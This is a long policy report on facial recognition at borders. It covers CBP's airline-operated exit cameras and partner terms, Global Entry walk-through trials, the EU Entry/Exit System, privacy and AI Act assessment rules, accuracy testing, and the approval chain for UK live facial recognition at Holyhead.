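CBP tried other methods before it settled on facial recognition. In 2015 it planned a year-long trial of handheld devices for checking departing passengers at up to 10 airports. Officials wanted to measure how long each check took, how often it succeeded and how many wanted people it found, according to Biometric Update's *Customs to conduct biometric exit pilot at 10 U.S. airports*. Representative Nanette Barragán, who chaired the 2022 hearing, told her colleagues that the agency had also tested iris scanning.

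In airports without exit inspections, fingerprinting departing travellers requires someone to stand at the gate and take the prints while the aircraft waits. Iris scans have to be compared with earlier ones, which few travellers have given. Photographs avoid both problems, because nearly every traveller has already supplied one for a passport or visa. By September 2024, only 3% of the travellers CBP has to check had no photograph available, excluding countries whose photographs it does not keep. The average match at a departure gate took about a third of a second.

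CBP also wanted to relieve its officers of data entry so that they could pay attention to the traveller, according to FedScoop. The agency's 2019 draft tender described starting inspections with a face and "information already in CBP holdings" instead of a passport. John Wagner of CBP argued to Congress in 2020 that the system helps privacy, because a gate agent who sees only a green tick on a screen learns less about a passenger than one who handles the passport.

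That is true of the gate agent, but the same advantages of using faces create a problem elsewhere. People have to cooperate to give a fingerprint and know they have given it, whereas a camera can take a usable picture of someone who hasn't noticed it, and the government already holds the photograph to compare it with.

### How airlines came to supply the cameras

In 2017 CBP decided to share the job of checking departures with the travel industry. CBP would build the matching service, and airlines, airports and cruise lines would connect their own equipment to it. CBP's *Facial Recognition LCCE* (2024), an estimate of the programme's lifetime cost, describes the service as "vendor neutral", meaning it works with any company's cameras. CBP designed it this way to attract private investment in self-boarding gates and baggage machines.

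Both CBP and the airline gain from the arrangement. CBP doesn't have to buy cameras for hundreds of gates or find officers to stand beside them. The airline can use one face match to board the passenger and, in CBP's current test, to meet its legal duty to check the passenger's identity. A CBP interviewee called what the airline gets "identity-as-a-service" in *Interview with US Customs and Border Protection* by SITA, which sells technology to airports. Airlines for America, the trade association, told the 2022 hearing that its members had worked with DHS on biometrics for more than ten years.

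*CBP facial recognition is a service for the airline industry*, published by Papers, Please!, a campaign site on the right to travel, takes the cost estimate as evidence of the system's real purpose. According to the estimate, the system would bring "significant benefits to air travel partners". The title is about half right. Congress had demanded biometric exit checks long before any airline could profit from them, but airlines did influence how CBP met that requirement, and the system has to be quick to attract their investment.

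### What an airline agrees to

An airline or airport that wants to connect to the system has to sign CBP's *Biometric Air Exit Business Requirements*. The November 2018 version has 20 numbered terms and a space for approval by an executive director in CBP's Office of Field Operations, who ranks some way below the officials who approve the programme.

The partner pays for the equipment, its maintenance and a reliable internet connection. It must send CBP a proposal with its schedule and testing plans, and identify the camera down to the serial number and software version. CBP then tests the connection in a trial environment and certifies it before giving the partner access to the live service. The partner may not use equipment from manufacturers that Congress has banned on security grounds, such as the Chinese camera maker Hikvision. The partner's suppliers must also accept all the relevant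 terms.

CBP wrote strong terms on data and inspection. The airline and its suppliers must delete each photograph as soon as they send it to TVS, and must agree on a way for CBP to check that they do. CBP may also examine their code, encryption and network connections. Barragán complained in 2022 that the agency had no robust system for using these audit rights.

The terms include little about accuracy. None of the 20 sets a maximum rate of false matches or false non-matches. This is understandable, since CBP does the matching and controls the threshold, and a separate technical guide covers the equipment. The IT Dashboard lists CBP's own target, a match rate of at least 96% at departure, and a result of 97% in September 2024. Nextgov's *CBP expands facial recognition for non-citizens at borders* gives 97% as the agency's minimum accuracy for the algorithm.

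A match rate reflects only false non-matches, so a system with a very low threshold would have a high match rate while letting impostors through. GAO found in 2020 that the programme met its requirement for false acceptances at departure gates, but the public dashboard has no figure for them. TVS processed about 4.7 million people at departure in the month to the end of February 2025. If the 97% match rate applied to all of them, around 140,000 did not match, which leaves a lot of work for people at the gate.

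Some of those people could miss a flight. When a US citizen does not match, gate staff should check the passport. When a foreigner does not match, they should call CBP, and if CBP does not respond in time, the airline may leave the passenger behind. The 2018 terms make the airline responsible for obeying the law and maintaining its equipment, but they do not cover compensation for the passenger or make the camera's manufacturer liable for a wrong result.

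Airlines also accept limits on what they can tell the public. CBP must approve any marketing about the programme in writing, and an airline has to coordinate with the agency before it releases anything about how TVS performs. An airline might well know from CBP's performance data that the system was failing at its gates, but it could not announce this without coordinating with CBP first. The agreements themselves were hard to obtain. EPIC, the privacy research group, got the 2018 terms through a freedom of information request. The ACLU asked for CBP's agreements and contracts with airlines and airports in January 2020, and CBP released documents to it during a lawsuit.

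### Walk-through cameras at 38 terminals

CBP's largest current purchase of this kind is for Global Entry, its programme for pre-vetted travellers. In September 2026 the agency asked for equipment at 38 airport terminals to compare people's faces as they walk, Kimery reported.

CBP had been working towards the request for more than two years. In August 2024 its *On The Move Biometric Facial Comparison Technology* (2024) invited companies to describe what they could offer and gave them four weeks to reply. The agency wanted "a continuous flow of travelers", according to Biometric Update's *CBP explores new facial capture tech for border entry*, but did not commit to buying anything. In July 2025 it asked vendors to help shape the requirements and draft the procurement documents, according to Biometric Update's *CBP biometric expansion at US borders moves ahead with new Global Entry*. By June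 2026 it was running trials at six airports. That autumn Philadelphia, one of the six, became the first to deploy the new arrival process.

Officials ordinarily ask manufacturers for help with requirements, and without it they might specify a camera that nobody can build. But a company may suggest requirements that its own product already meets. The consultation also let vendors discuss the design with CBP for two years before most travellers had any reason to know about it.

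Sean Cudahy, an aviation reporter, went through one of the trials without realising it. *Global Entry trials new camera capture tech at 6 major airports* (Cudahy, 2026) describes how he walked into the customs hall at San Francisco, where an officer called out his name and told him he was good to go. He had not posed for a photograph or even seen a camera. CBP told him the technology would make travel more efficient while maintaining security. He notes that photographs remain optional, and Global Entry's kiosks had taken them for years.

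Global Entry members applied to join and supplied a photograph, so they have less cause for complaint than most. But the 2024 request covered busy CBP entry points in general. If the agency puts the same cameras over the ordinary queue, people will no longer pause in front of a camera, which is when they would naturally object. A US citizen's right to decline will then depend on noticing a sign in time.

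DHS is making later purchases easier too. In the same month it sought suppliers for a government-wide contract for fingerprint, face, iris and palm devices, with a ceiling of more than $440 million. Wilkinson (2026), in *DHS plans $440M governmentwide investment in biometric capture devices*, reported that DHS would choose at least three suppliers in each category, based on availability, technical approval and price. Agencies can then order from those suppliers as needed. DHS argued, plausibly, that separate purchases had produced "inconsistent standards" and wasted its buying power. But a planning notice a day earlier had given the value only as $100 million or more and left out the other agencies. Companies then had less than two weeks to bid, so outsiders had little chance to comment on the wider purchase.

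### Europe: one database and many buyers

In 2019 eu-LISA hired IBM, Atos and Leonardo to build the central Entry/Exit System (EES) under a contract worth about €142 million. The following year it gave IDEMIA and Sopra Steria a framework contract worth about €302 million for the shared service that matches fingerprints and faces across several EU databases.

The Commission had hoped to start the EES in 2020, but it did not begin until 12 October 2025. National equipment caused much of the trouble that followed. From 10 December, each country had to run the system, with all its biometric functions, at a tenth or more of its border crossings. Italy and the Netherlands apparently missed even that target because they lacked equipment or trained staff. At least three serious outages occurred in the first months, one lasting up to two days. Most of the problems were in national connections and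 local components.

France already had automated gates, called Parafe, at its airports before the EES began, but they did not work with the new system. France had bought them to read passports and compare faces. For the EES, a gate must also exchange records with the central database so that the visit counts towards the traveller's 90 days.

The division of contracts makes such failures awkward to pursue. A government can enforce its contract with the maker of its gates, and eu-LISA can enforce its contract with the builders of the central system, but neither can enforce the other's. If eu-LISA fined its suppliers for every week of delay, the maker of a French gate would pay nothing. The United States has a similar gap between CBP and an airline's camera supplier, which CBP tries to close by requiring the airline to pass CBP's terms on to the supplier.

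### Does the purchase come before the decision?

Critics of border facial recognition often argue that agencies settle policy by buying systems. The best evidence is the draft tender that CBP published in August 2019. Biometric Update's *CBP publishes draft tender for facial recognition services for biometric entry* valued the tender at about $960 million. Nextgov's *CBP Plans to Use Facial Recognition For ‘All Passenger Applications’* (2019) gave its scope in the headline. DHS proposed the rule allowing face scans of all foreign travellers 15 months later and finished it only in 2025. By then CBP had piloted exit checks at 57 airports, and Jeramie Scott of EPIC had called the technology "a powerful surveillance tool ... with no rules in place".

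CBP's defenders can reasonably reply that Congress had already ordered biometric exit checks, so the agency was not inventing a policy, and that issuing a draft tender is not the same as buying a system. Officials also learn things from trials that they can't learn from comments on a proposed rule. If DHS had written a detailed rule around fingerprints before the 2015 trial, it might have committed airlines to a method that CBP later gave up.

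That argument justifies trials better than it justifies a tender for nearly a billion dollars. In the United States, Congress required biometric checks, but it was largely CBP, through its purchases and agreements, that chose to use faces, with cameras that airlines own and passengers may not notice. The public could comment on the system in 2020, when much of it was already running. The criticism mostly fails in the EU, because legislators voted for facial images in 2017, before eu-LISA signed its main contracts.

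CBP has not yet bought most of the equipment it needs to scan people in cars. Officials told GAO that they would begin with vehicles entering the country, then turn to pedestrians and vehicles leaving it. Scanning vehicles requires cameras that can identify the people inside at speed and from different angles. The agency has held demonstrations and compared alternatives, and plans to ask for bids. CBP will presumably have chosen the cameras by the time DHS publishes its promised notice about scanning drivers.

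## What must be tested and assessed before it is switched on?

After an agency buys a face-matching system, its officials must document the risks before using it on travellers, and some rules also require them to test it. In the United States, DHS officials write and approve nearly all of these documents themselves, and the department's most demanding testing rule disappeared from its website in February 2025. In Europe, an outside data protection regulator can forbid a system. The EU's AI Act will require testing of some border systems, but amendments passed in July 2026 postponed those rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

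In January 2025 DHS reported that its fully operational systems, such as identity checks at airports and ports of entry, worked more than 99% of the time. But much of the testing relied on cooperative volunteers, and the headline figures leave out false matches.

### Privacy assessments in the United States

At DHS, the first document is a privacy threshold analysis, a short questionnaire in which a system's managers describe what personal information it collects and who can see it. Privacy officials use the answers to decide whether the system needs a privacy impact assessment, a longer document that examines the risks. DHS does not routinely publish threshold analyses, and the public has learned of some only through reporters.

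A threshold analysis can hold a system back only if officials finish it before launch. In September 2025 ICE's privacy office approved a ten-page analysis of a face-matching app for local police one day after the app's listed launch date, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*. The analysis described the project as still in development, so the launch may have been delayed. Even so, the agency that wanted the app also approved the analysis.

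The E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to complete a privacy impact assessment before they develop or buy technology that collects information about identifiable people. At DHS, the system's managers draft the assessment with their agency's privacy staff, and the department's chief privacy officer signs it. The Act also requires agencies to publish the assessment where practicable, and DHS has published several on face matching at the border.

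These assessments usually set each risk beside the measure meant to reduce it. In the assessment for face matching at Global Entry kiosks, DHS acknowledged that someone might steal or misuse the new information and explained how it would limit that risk, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Global Entry facial recognition program to expand nationwide*. This helps outsiders see what officials considered and what they missed. But the department judges whether its own remedies are good enough, and the Act does not require it to abandon a system whose risks remain high.

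An agency can also greatly expand its use of a system before it finishes assessing it. By January 2025 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, had installed identity-checking machines at more than 80 airports and hoped to reach over 400, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, examined the programme that year and found that TSA had repeatedly called it a pilot and had still not produced a comprehensive privacy impact assessment of the system, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*.

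### Directive 026-11

In September 2023 DHS adopted a stricter rule, Directive 026-11, covering all its use of face recognition and face capture (taking a usable picture of a face). In its announcement, reproduced by NMNN (2023), DHS promised to test every use thoroughly. US citizens gained a right to opt out of certain uses unrelated to law enforcement. Officials could not take enforcement action solely because the software had identified someone, and a human examiner had to review a possible match before anyone acted on it.

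Under the directive, DHS's chief information officer approved each technology for use, in coordination with the head of the agency that wanted it, HSToday reported. The department's science directorate designed the accuracy measures and test procedures, while its policy office was responsible for compliance. In an emergency, an agency head could ask the chief information officer for written approval lasting 30 days. The privacy and civil rights offices had to be notified, but the agency had 30 days to start the usual compliance work, so it could begin using an untested system.

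The DHS directive comes closer to a real sign-off before use than any other American document described here, because a named official had to approve the technology and could presumably refuse. Its weakness is that the same official oversaw the technology's acquisition and implementation. Eric Hysen, who held the post in 2023, also became the department's chief AI officer on the day DHS announced the directive. A privacy officer with a veto would have been more independent, though probably less able to judge the technology.

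The oversight board's staff found that DHS's chief privacy officer had failed to conduct a compliance review of TSA's face recognition that the directive required, according to EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA’s Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025). The directive did lead to the test results that DHS published in January 2025, the most detailed the department had released by then.

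The directive was still on the DHS website on 14 February 2025 but was removed shortly afterwards, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*. Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy* reported that a DHS spokesperson attributed the removal to routine website maintenance and denied any change in policy. But DHS could not confirm to the oversight board's staff that the directive was still official policy. The staff recommended that DHS either restore the directive and publicly affirm it or issue something similar. Illinois and Chicago, which are suing over immigration enforcement there, allege that DHS had rescinded the directive by 14 February. In January 2026 it was still unclear whether the directive remained official policy.

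If the spokesperson was right, CBP must still test its systems under the directive. But DHS did not confirm this to the oversight board, which would have settled the matter. It seems safest to assume that the directive no longer restrains an official who would rather ignore it. US citizens' choice about face scans at the departure gate doesn't depend on the directive, because DHS restated it when it issued the 2025 rule on face scans. The requirement to test for bias is less secure. Without the directive, the main remaining requirement comes from the White House.

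### The White House rules and the public inventory

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It sets minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact AI", meaning AI that could have significant effects on the public. These include testing before use and an AI impact assessment. A face search that helps an officer decide whether to admit or detain someone should qualify as high-impact. The agency must have a plan to stop using a high-impact system that performs badly until the system complies, and it must give the system up if it cannot adequately reduce the risks.

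That goes further than the privacy laws, but the agency applies the rule to itself. Its chief AI officer may waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or impede critical operations, according to Mondaq's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order*. Waivers need annual certification, and the officer can revoke them. The exception for critical operations is broad, because a border agency could claim it for almost anything that keeps passport queues moving.

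The chief AI officer can also exempt a pilot if it is limited in scale and duration. People must be able to opt in or out where possible, and the agency must still follow the minimum practices where practicable. These conditions are stricter than those for waivers. A programme at 80 airports would be hard to describe as limited in scale.

Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to comply with the memorandum. The deadline has passed, but that is poor evidence that DHS tested any particular system, because an agency could also comply through a waiver or a pilot exemption.

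DHS also publishes an *AI use case inventory* (2025), which gives each system's status (pre-deployment, deployment or inactive) and indicates whether it uses face recognition or face capture. If a system might affect people's safety or rights, the entry adds the risks that officials identified, what they did about them and whether they complied with the previous White House memorandum, M-24-10. DHS writes the entries itself, and the inventory cannot stop a system from being used. But a journalist or a member of Congress can use it to find out that a system exists and ask for the documents behind it.

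### Data protection and equality assessments in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people. The organisation responsible for the data, such as a national border police force, must write the assessment and take advice from its data protection officer. The assessment must describe the system, judge whether the intrusion is necessary and proportionate, and set out how the organisation will reduce the risks. The GDPR does not require a named official to sign the assessment or the organisation to publish it.

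If the risk would remain high despite these measures, the organisation must consult the national data protection regulator before it starts. The regulator has eight weeks to give written advice, can extend that deadline by six weeks, and may forbid the use. None of the American documents gives an outsider that power. But the organisation itself decides whether the remaining risk is high, so if it judges its safeguards sufficient, it does not have to consult the regulator.

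Another exception could matter for the Entry/Exit System (EES). An authority may skip the assessment when a law already regulates the specific use of the data and legislators had a data protection assessment in front of them when they passed it. The European Commission published an impact assessment with its 2016 proposal for the EES, so a government could argue that it need not write another for its own border posts. That would be unfortunate, because the 2016 document could hardly have covered the cameras and gates that each country later bought.

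Britain kept similar data protection rules after it left the EU, and its regulator can also order an organisation to stop. British public bodies must also consider equality. The law does not prescribe a form or signature for an equality assessment, but a court can find that an authority has failed in its duty, as the Court of Appeal did in *Bridges*. The quality of an equality assessment therefore depends on the evidence the authority has gathered about its own software.

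The EU's closest equivalent to Britain's general duty is in the AI Act, which will require public bodies to assess how most high-risk systems affect fundamental rights before they first use them. They must then notify the national authority that supervises AI products.

### What the AI Act covers, and when

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists those uses but excludes biometric systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. Its separate entry on border control also excludes the verification of travel documents. An e-gate that compares a passenger's face with their passport photograph should therefore fall outside the high-risk rules.

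The Act classes remote biometric identification as high-risk and defines it as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. The live cameras that Britain has tried at Holyhead would fit that definition if an EU country used them. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned most real-time remote identification by police in publicly accessible places. That ban probably does not cover passport halls, because the Act's preamble excludes border control areas from the meaning of "publicly accessible".

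An EU version of CBP's Traveler Verification Service, which runs a gallery search at the boarding gate, would very likely be high-risk. The search is harder to classify as remote, because the passenger looks into the camera. But Annex III also covers systems that authorities use to detect, recognise or identify people in border control, and a gallery search identifies people.

Under the EU's AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. For remote identification, the Act also requires two people to confirm a match, with exceptions. The supplier must show that the system conforms to the Act before anyone puts it into service. If a biometric system for immigration authorities needs an outside check, a public supervisory authority carries it out. Under the Act's scope clause, the supplier's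 duties apply wherever it is based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up text). Border authorities' systems go into a part of the EU's AI register that the public cannot see.

The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and Council agreed to one in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready.

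| System | Treatment under the AI Act | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one check of a traveller against a passport | Not high-risk | Never, under the present text |
| Identification system first put on the market or into service from 2 December 2027 | High-risk | Immediately |
| Earlier identification system with a significant design change after that date | High-risk | When the design changes |
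| Earlier identification system intended for public authorities, with no such change | High-risk | By 2 August 2030 |
| AI components of the EES and other large EU databases, in use before 2 August 2027 | Separate timetable | By 31 December 2030 |

As of December 2026, no European border agency has to meet the high-risk requirements. A government that switches on an identification system in November 2027 could wait until August 2030 to comply, provided it doesn't significantly change the design. If it switches the system on a month later, it has to comply from the first day, which gives agencies an incentive to buy early.

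The EES has the longest grace period. Most of its checks are one-to-one, but officers can also search the whole database when a traveller fails verification or appears to have no file. The AI components that carry out those searches have until the end of 2030 to comply, more than five years after the system began operating. Data protection law applies to them in the meantime.

### What the accuracy tests found

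NIST tests algorithms on large collections of stored photographs. For its 2019 study of demographic differences, it ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The State Department, DHS and the FBI supplied the images, according to HSToday's *New CBP website explains, promotes safety and health benefits*. In one-to-one matching, NIST found more false matches among Asian and African American faces than among white ones, particularly for African American women. False matches were also more common among the old and the young.

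Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such dramatic gap between Asian and white faces. This suggests that the gap comes at least partly from how developers build and train the software, and that they can reduce it.

Algorithms have improved a great deal since 2019, and NIST continues to test new ones, so the gaps it found then may differ in size from those in the software at a border in 2026. The finding that some groups get more false matches still matters because an agency usually sets one threshold for everybody. If that threshold produces more false matches for one group, an impostor from that group can more easily use a lookalike's passport. With a watchlist, members of that group face more wrongful stops.

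DHS's January 2025 report covered eight uses of face recognition and face capture, including uses by CBP and TSA. The department combined its own tests with operating statistics and third-party results. Its science directorate ran scenario tests of TSA's checkpoint machines in 2023 and 2024, in which more than 1,600 volunteers went through the process under controlled conditions. The machines took a usable picture more than 99% of the time overall, and matched it with the photograph on an identity document at a rate also above 99%. Matching succeeded for 98% of volunteers who identified as Black or African American, the lowest rate of any group. DHS did not consider the variation between groups significant, Nextgov reported.

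The CBP results were similar. Matching worked 98% of the time for people with darker skin and more than 99% for people with lighter skin, according to MeriTalk. At Global Entry portals, it worked 97% of the time for people aged 18 to 30. Biometric Update's *DHS releases ‘comprehensive’ report on use of face biometric systems* notes that no group in CBP's tests scored below 97%.

That 97% is the lowest score in a test, but people could easily mistake it for a standard because Nextgov reported the same figure as the minimum accuracy for CBP's algorithm. Unlike a minimum standard, the test score does not oblige an agency to act when a system falls below it, and it might have been lower with different volunteers.

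Success rates also make differences between groups look small. A system that succeeds for 97% of one group and 99% of another fails three times as often for the first group, or 3,000 times per 100,000 travellers rather than 1,000. DHS cautioned that it had designed its CBP tests to detect only differences of 5 percentage points or more, so it could not tell whether the smaller gaps were real.

Suppose, for example, that DHS tested 300 people from each of two groups, and the software matched 97% of one and 99% of the other. That would be nine failures against three, and a few photographs that happened to be poor could explain the difference. DHS would need to test many more volunteers to find out whether a gap of that size was real. Until it does, it can conclude only that CBP's software probably doesn't differ greatly in how well it recognises different groups, but may differ slightly.

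These percentages, like CBP's match rate at departure, reflect only false non-matches, but the gaps NIST found in 2019 were in false matches. DHS could therefore report excellent results for every group even if one had a much higher rate of false matches.

### Why a crowded gate is harder

NIST tests use existing photographs, but airport equipment first has to take one. The chance that a passenger gets through without help is the chance of a usable picture multiplied by the chance that the software then matches it. In DHS's tests of a TSA pilot for pre-vetted travellers, face capture worked 93% of the time and matching more than 99%. Multiplying 0.93 by 0.99 gives about 0.92, so roughly one passenger in twelve would have needed help, even though matching almost always worked.

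The fault was in the algorithm that checks whether a photograph contains a face. It was right between 88% and 97% of the time, depending on skin tone, race, gender and age. Biometric Update reported that TSA added a step, lasting two or three seconds, in which staff take the photograph manually, and that it planned to evaluate new algorithms. This is a good argument for testing before full deployment, because DHS found the problem while the system was still a pilot and TSA dealt with it with a small change.

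Scenario tests include the camera, but they can't fully reproduce conditions at a gate. Volunteers generally follow instructions and have time to do so, whereas passengers may be tired, wearing hats, holding children or looking at their phones, with sunlight behind them. Results also depend on the age and quality of the stored photographs and the size of the gallery.

In an early audit of CBP's exit checks, the DHS inspector general found that the agency had confirmed only 85% of passengers biometrically, although the technology had matched 98% in demonstrations, according to Biometric Update's *CBP does not have data to assess racial bias*. On a flight of 300 people, that means 45 manual checks instead of 6. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, since the lower one probably includes passengers the camera never photographed, but gate staff have to deal with those passengers too.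 CBP's more recent match rate of 97% at departure suggests that it has improved, unless that figure excludes passengers who were not photographed.

Results from gates in use would settle some of this, but agencies collect limited data from them. CBP's privacy officer, Debra Danisek, said at the time of the audit that the agency did not record passengers' race and so could not measure whether the system failed more often for some racial groups. She said CBP would investigate a pattern of complaints. Such a pattern is unlikely to appear, because passengers who fail to match cannot tell whether the software, the lighting or an old passport photograph caused the failure.

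TSA's machines normally delete a passenger's photograph after a match, which protects privacy but destroys the evidence an auditor would need. The agency can set them to record data for testing, and has done so in limited field trials whose results DHS's science directorate reviews. Even then, false matches are hard to find. The agency can count failures to match because those passengers have to see a member of staff, but when an impostor matches and walks through, the system records a success. An agency has to send testers to the gate with other people's documents to measure how often that happens.

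## Who authorises a live deployment, and who can pause it?

Most border systems need approval once and then run indefinitely, but live facial recognition at British ports needs written approval for each deployment. Immigration Enforcement, the part of the Home Office that looks for people who have broken immigration law, must get this approval, which lasts no more than three days. A commander can stop the cameras at any moment. But every official who must agree to a deployment works for the Home Office, the department that wants it. In the European Union, national governments could temporarily pause face checks, mainly to shorten queues, until that power expired in September 2026.

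The British procedure comes from two Home Office documents issued in February 2026, *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* and *Immigration Enforcement Live Facial Recognition Policy Document*. Much of it follows police practice. For example, officials have to consider that people expect more privacy in a quiet suburban park than on a busy street in central London, although they may currently use the cameras only at ports.

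The February version applied to the most recent trial with published results, but officials may have changed some of the steps since. In October, *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reported rules on watchlist safeguards, cooperation with the police and accuracy thresholds.

### Getting approval

Immigration Enforcement's live facial recognition team plans and books every deployment. For each one, the team needs an intelligence case, including reasonable grounds to suspect that at least one person on the watchlist will pass the chosen place while the cameras are on. This test gets easier to meet as the watchlist grows. With 6,500 people on a list, an official could reasonably expect one of them to use a busy port eventually, without knowing anyone's travel plans.

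The senior responsible officer, who answers for the live facial recognition programme, must authorise the deployment. An authorising officer must also sign it off and explain the decision in a written authority. This officer must be at least a Grade 7, a management grade just below the top ranks of the civil service.

The written authority must state the deployment's aim and the legal powers behind it, and show that the cameras are necessary and "not just desirable". The authorising officer must explain why the benefit outweighs the intrusion on everyone who walks past, and why no less intrusive method would work. They also approve the criteria for the watchlist, review the data protection and equality assessments, and confirm that the match threshold will be above 0.64. The policy requires them to record the alternatives they rejected.

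Under the February rules, the watchlist may include people under a deportation order and people wanted on a charge or court warrant for an immigration offence. The first version of the rules, published in November 2025, allowed only people under deportation orders, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office live facial recognition adoption begins with POC at ports* (2025). Staff may load the list no more than 24 hours before the deployment starts, which reduces the risk of stopping someone whose case has since been resolved.

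The authorising officer should notify a director in Immigration Enforcement seven days before a deployment. The director can veto the deployment or ask for changes, but doesn't authorise it. This is a weaker check than requiring the director's signature, because the deployment can go ahead even if the director doesn't read the papers. The department's register of deployments must name the authorising officer and the commanders, but it need not name the director.

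The authorising officer must also tell the local police. The department should announce the deployment on its website, but can choose not to if publicity would defeat the purpose. On 16 February it announced the Holyhead trial, planned for the week beginning 23 February, by adding it to *Live facial recognition in Immigration Enforcement*. The Irish government was also told in advance, because the passengers would be coming from Dublin. Ireland's justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, confirmed this but said British immigration measures were "entirely a matter for the UK authorities", according to The Detail's *Irish officials warned before mass facial recognition scans on Dublin–Holyhead route*.

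One written authority covers up to three days, after which the team has to apply again. There is no limit on consecutive applications, so Immigration Enforcement could in principle keep a camera at a port all year, but an authorising officer would have to justify it in writing about ten times a month.

The paperwork for the February trial must have been rushed, because the procedures were still changing after the date by which the authorising officer should have applied them. The cameras started on 24 February, so the director should have been told by the 17th. The update history of the Home Office's *Live facial recognition standard operating procedures* (2025) shows that officials finished the new version on the 19th and put it online on the 24th.

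### Who can stop the cameras

British police forces use the titles Gold, Silver and Bronze for the people who set an operation's strategy, turn it into a plan and carry it out. Immigration Enforcement has adopted the system.

| Official | Minimum grade | Power over a deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Senior responsible officer | Not specified | Must authorise it |
| Authorising officer | Grade 7 | Signs the written authority |
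| Director | Director | Can veto it beforehand |
| Gold commander | Grade 7 | Has strategic command and overall responsibility for keeping it lawful |
| Silver commander | Senior Executive Officer or immigration inspector | Has tactical command and can suspend or end it |
| Bronze commander | Not specified | Directs officers, normally at the port |

Gold may also be the authorising officer. The same Grade 7 official can then decide that a deployment is necessary, command it and receive the report on it, which staff should normally submit within 31 days. The senior responsible officer must still agree, and the director can object. But Gold's job includes keeping the operation within the written authority, and an official who wrote that authority would be checking their own work.

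Silver, who can be a grade more junior than Gold, has "absolute authority" to suspend or end the deployment. The policy mentions crowds blocking the camera, bad weather and poor light as reasons to stop. Silver must also be satisfied that the cameras are still necessary and proportionate, and that there are enough officers to respond to alerts. The system's operator must report any concerns about its performance to Silver.

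Silver is supposed to review all this every two hours and record the result. At Holyhead in February, the cameras ran for three to eleven minutes at a time, presumably as ferries unloaded, and for about an hour in total over three days. In one nine-minute session they scanned 653 faces. The sessions were too short for a two-hourly review to interrupt, so in practice Silver's decision was whether to switch the system on again for the next ferry.

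The power to stop is probably the best part of the procedure, because Silver can use it immediately, without asking anyone. Stopping because of glare is easy, but stopping because the scanning is disproportionate is harder, since Silver has to contradict a superior who justified the scanning in writing a week earlier and who may also be Gold.

An alert leads to a stop only if two officers agree that the photographs match. A police officer compares them first, because the police currently supply and operate the equipment. If that officer thinks they match, an immigration officer reviews them and, if they agree, sends a description to a colleague, who approaches the passenger. Passengers can refuse to walk past the camera. Immigration officers have no power to make them, and avoiding the camera is not enough reason to question someone.

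Afterwards Silver has to make sure that someone evaluates the deployment, counting the faces scanned, the true and false alerts and the people stopped. The central register records these results with the name and rank of the authorising officer and the command team, so the department can identify who approved a deployment if it turns out to have been unlawful. The public can't identify the officer from the department's published tables because they don't include names.

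The rules on keeping evidence conflict. Staff must delete all personal data from an alert within 24 hours, but the policy also provides for keeping the pictures behind each alert so that reviewers can check the system's accuracy. Someone who was stopped by mistake and complains two days later would want to know which rule the officers had followed.

### What happened at Holyhead

Holyhead receives ferries from Dublin. Travellers between Britain and Ireland don't normally go through immigration control, because both belong to the Common Travel Area. The Home Office chose the port because intelligence indicated that people were using this route to return in breach of deportation orders, according to The Detail's *Dublin-Holyhead facial recognition trial scans thousands but finds no matches*. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), which the department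 later updated with the February figures, gives results by session, which total 10,264 faces.

| Dates | Faces scanned | People on the watchlist | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–12 November 2025 | 2,038 | 1,942 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 27–29 November 2025 | 5,474 | About 4,867 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 24–26 February 2026 | 2,752 | 6,535 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Both alerts in November were correct. Officers stopped both people and arrested one. The watchlist had 4,868 people in the session that led to the arrest and 4,867 in all the other sessions that week. The difference may be a typing error. If it isn't, someone added a name for that session, and the system may have found that person. The arrest would then look more like a response to a specific tip than the result of searching for thousands of people.

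For February, the table lists two interventions and two arrests but no alerts, and the Home Office did not explain to The Detail how the arrests were connected to the system. Officers may have recognised the two people themselves or stopped them for some other reason. If either person was on the watchlist and walked past the camera, the system failed to flag them.

The policing minister told Parliament in a written answer, *Holyhead Port* (Jones, 2026), that the November trials cost £50,000. This covered six days of technical support from the police and the production of the watchlist. That is £25,000 per alert, or about £6.70 per face. Trials usually cost more per result than an established service, so these figures are a poor guide to the cost of regular use. The Home Office did not disclose the cost of the February trial.

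Critics focused on proportionality. Olga Cronin of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked how it could be proportionate to scan more than 10,000 people "with no connection to wrongdoing". Llinos Medi, the local MP, had similar concerns. Elizabeth Farries of University College Dublin called the benefit "minimal", which is fair on these figures. She also argued that the results show the technology does not work reliably in real conditions, but even a perfect system would produce no alerts if nobody on the watchlist got off the ferry.

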